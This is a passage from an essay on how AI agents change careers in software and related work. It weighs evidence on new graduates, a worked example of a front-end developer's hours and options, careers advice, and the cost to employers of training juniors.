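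She also has to learn the skill well, which AI may make harder. A generalist who has agents do the difficult parts of a new field could finish a year of projects like the junior patent lawyers, with better output but no better judgement. The skill may also lose its value. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* that AI can lower the expertise people need to enter an occupation. In their account, higher productivity raises the occupation's pay while newcomers lower it, and the net effect depends on which is stronger. A field that has become easy for her to enter has probably become easy for many others.

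### A new entrant

The evidence on new graduates conflicts. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI is initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them work in lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu found no such deterioration, but they measured unemployment, which misses graduates who take worse-paid jobs.

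The best option for displaced specialists is checking AI's work, but this is mostly closed to beginners, who haven't yet learned what to look for. If Ide is right, beginners should choose a first job for the people they will learn from, even if another pays more. He cites older research in which a weak job market changed where young people started, with lasting effects on their pay and skills. Gaur's results suggest that beginners should also consider several starting points that lead to the same senior job. None of this research tested the advice on graduates in the AI era.

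She can also practise without AI before she uses it, for example by trying to find a bug herself, then asking an agent and working out why its answer differs from hers. The patent trial gives a reason to do this, but it didn't test whether such practice helps. This practice takes time, and a student who works this way may get lower marks than classmates who don't.

The advice to find a good mentor stops working if too many people follow it. In Ide's model, more novices want to work for the best experts, even unpaid, than those experts can take, and automation reduces the number of places. People who enter technical work without a degree face another difficulty. They often move from low-paid to better-paid work through "gateway" jobs, and almost half of the routes out of these jobs are highly exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*.

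### A front-end developer with six years' experience

Many people are in more than one of these positions at once. Suppose a front-end developer has worked for six years at a company that sells booking software to clinics. The hours in the table are invented, but the longer reviews are based on Chen and Stratton's results, and the new competition from back-end engineers is based on SignalFire's.

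| Task | Hours a week before agents | Hours with agents | Who else can do it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building screens from a designer's drawings | 16 | 4 | Back-end engineers, designers |
| Fixing display faults in different browsers | 6 | 3 | Back-end engineers, if the fault is simple |
| Writing tests | 4 | 1 | Most engineers |
| Reviewing front-end code | 4 | 8 | Few people |
| Making pages fast and usable for disabled people | 4 | 4 | Few people |
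| Working out with clinics what a screen should do | 6 | 6 | Product managers, designers |
| Total | 40 | 26 | |

If the company employs five such developers, it pays for 200 hours a week but now needs only 130. Unless it wants about 54% more front-end work, it needs at most four of them. The developer would usually be called a specialist whose main task AI has taken over, but 18 of her 26 remaining hours go to tasks that take as long as before.

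She could specialise in making pages fast and accessible. In the example, AI has not reduced the hours this takes, and few people can do it well. But the five developers together spend only 20 hours a week on it, which is half a full-time job. To do only this work, she would have to join a much larger company or sell the service to several small ones.

A software engineer could become an AI engineer. Lightcast's *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?* finds that software engineers who change roles increasingly go into AI and machine-learning engineering. In Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes*, "AI project coordinator" is the fastest-growing destination for people who switch, and AI engineer is in the top five. Both companies sell workforce data, and their figures leave out people who tried to switch and failed. Some of the switchers may only have changed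 their job titles. A British head of engineering told Orosz that many applicants now call themselves senior AI engineers but can show little work to support the title.

Someone who leaves work for six months to study AI engineering loses half a year's pay. With the 19% pay premium that Pave found for AI engineers, they would earn that back in about 2.6 years (0.5/0.19), ignoring the cost of the course. If half of the premium exists because AI engineers work for better employers or are more able, it would take more than five years, and by then enough others may have learned the same skills to remove the premium.

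The third option is to learn server work in her current job and to take whole features from a clinic's request to a working release. That would make her a hybrid builder, the kind of person the Los Angeles start-up was looking for. She will compete with back-end engineers who are moving into interface work. They know what goes wrong on a server, but she has the advantage of knowing how a receptionist uses the screen while a patient waits.

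The "GenAI wall", the limit on how far AI can help people work outside their expertise, is likely to be higher for a front-end developer moving into back-end work than for a back-end developer moving the other way. Both can see a misplaced button, but a fault that lets two patients book the same appointment may not appear until the system is busy. The front-end developer would need a back-end colleague to review her work for a year or so, which would use up some of the time the company saved.

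On this evidence, the third option is the best starting point, mainly because she would stay on full pay and could stop if it went badly. If her manager lets her use the 14 spare hours a week, she will have more than 600 hours for it in a year. The evidence that it will raise her pay is weak. The manager might also respond to the spare hours by cutting the team, so she should suggest the arrangement before the company plans next year's staffing.

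The move could also leave her with a CV like the London engineer's, with six years of front-end work and then two years of a bit of everything. To avoid this, she could describe herself by the product she knows, and ask colleagues to vouch for features she has built from start to finish. Orosz's interviews suggest that this matters. One company receives about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two are relevant, and its chief executive mostly no longer reads them. It made its recent hires through personal contacts or its own LinkedIn searches.

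### What the advisers recommend

Advice on AI and careers usually starts from what employers say they want. Jones, for example, took his seven skills from job adverts. *How not to lose your job to AI*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from economics and argues that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks. 80,000 Hours expects average wages to rise at first, because the tasks AI can't do will hold back growth and become more valuable, and to fall later.

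| Advice | What supports it | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the skills needed to run AI systems (Jones) | Adverts that ask for AI skills grew by 69% in 2025 | Whether someone who learns them gets such a job |
| Show finished work instead of certificates (Jones) | Hiring managers told Orosz that they distrust polished CVs | Whether employers look at the work, now that AI can produce that too |
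| Find jobs through people who know your work (a theme of Orosz's interviews) | Managers and applicants both report it | How much comes from the contacts and how much from being good enough to have them |
| Build skills that AI lacks (80,000 Hours) | Accounting clerks' pay rose after software took their easier tasks | Which skills AI will still lack in five years |
| Take on work that used to belong to experienced staff (implied by PwC's results) | Entry-level adverts grew where employers added such skills | Whether a graduate can learn these skills before someone hires her |

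80,000 Hours' argument leaves out the supply of workers. A programmer who chooses a skill only because AI lacks it could end up like the inventory clerks, whose remaining work almost anyone could do. She also needs to consider how long the skill would take others to learn.

PwC's result is the hardest for a beginner to use, because people usually learn to manage others and deal with difficult clients on the job. Employers who ask graduates for these skills are in effect asking for experience. PwC's way of counting new skills may also have exaggerated how well these roles did.

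None of these advisers compared people who followed their advice with similar people who didn't. A training provider with more applicants than places could test part of the advice by assigning places by lottery and, two years later, comparing the jobs and pay of applicants who got a place with those of applicants who didn't.

### What employers and governments would have to supply

A worker can't do most of this alone. The front-end developer needs spare hours and a colleague to review her server code, and a graduate needs someone to hire her before she is useful. Employers pay for this support upfront and may not benefit from it.

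Suppose that a junior costs a firm $30,000 a year more than the AI that could do her work, and that training her takes three years, for a total of $90,000. For the next three years, she earns whichever firm employs her $50,000 a year more than her pay, or $150,000 in total. If she has an even chance of leaving as soon as she is trained, her first employer can expect only $75,000 back and won't hire her. The industry as a whole would still have gained $60,000 if it had.

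Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, said that if he ran the council now and had to choose between 20 economists and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he defends that view but worries about people who learn by doing such work. He says the essay is opinion, but it describes an incentive that most employers of junior analysts and programmers now face.

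Employers could remove some obstacles cheaply. Ramírez and colleagues point out that companies can change the credentials they merely prefer, while changing those the law requires usually takes government action. Most credential requirements for software jobs are company preferences. Keeping junior work for juniors costs more, and a firm that does so may lose business to one that doesn't. Yu and Moon's two contrasting accounts suggest that large companies with formal training can probably bear this more easily than start-ups.

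Governments could change firms' incentives. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026) models an economy in which people learn by working and some then become managers. Cheaper technology makes people better off if the economy starts with a high rate of learning, but can push an economy with a low rate into a "human-capital trap". In the model, the best policy taxes profits from automation and, at the same rate, subsidises what firms spend on maintaining the most advanced tasks that managers do. A tax office would have to separate automation profits from other profits, which is hard when the same AI agent replaces one employee's work and speeds up another's. A subsidy for each junior a firm trains would be simpler, though some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the juniors anyway.
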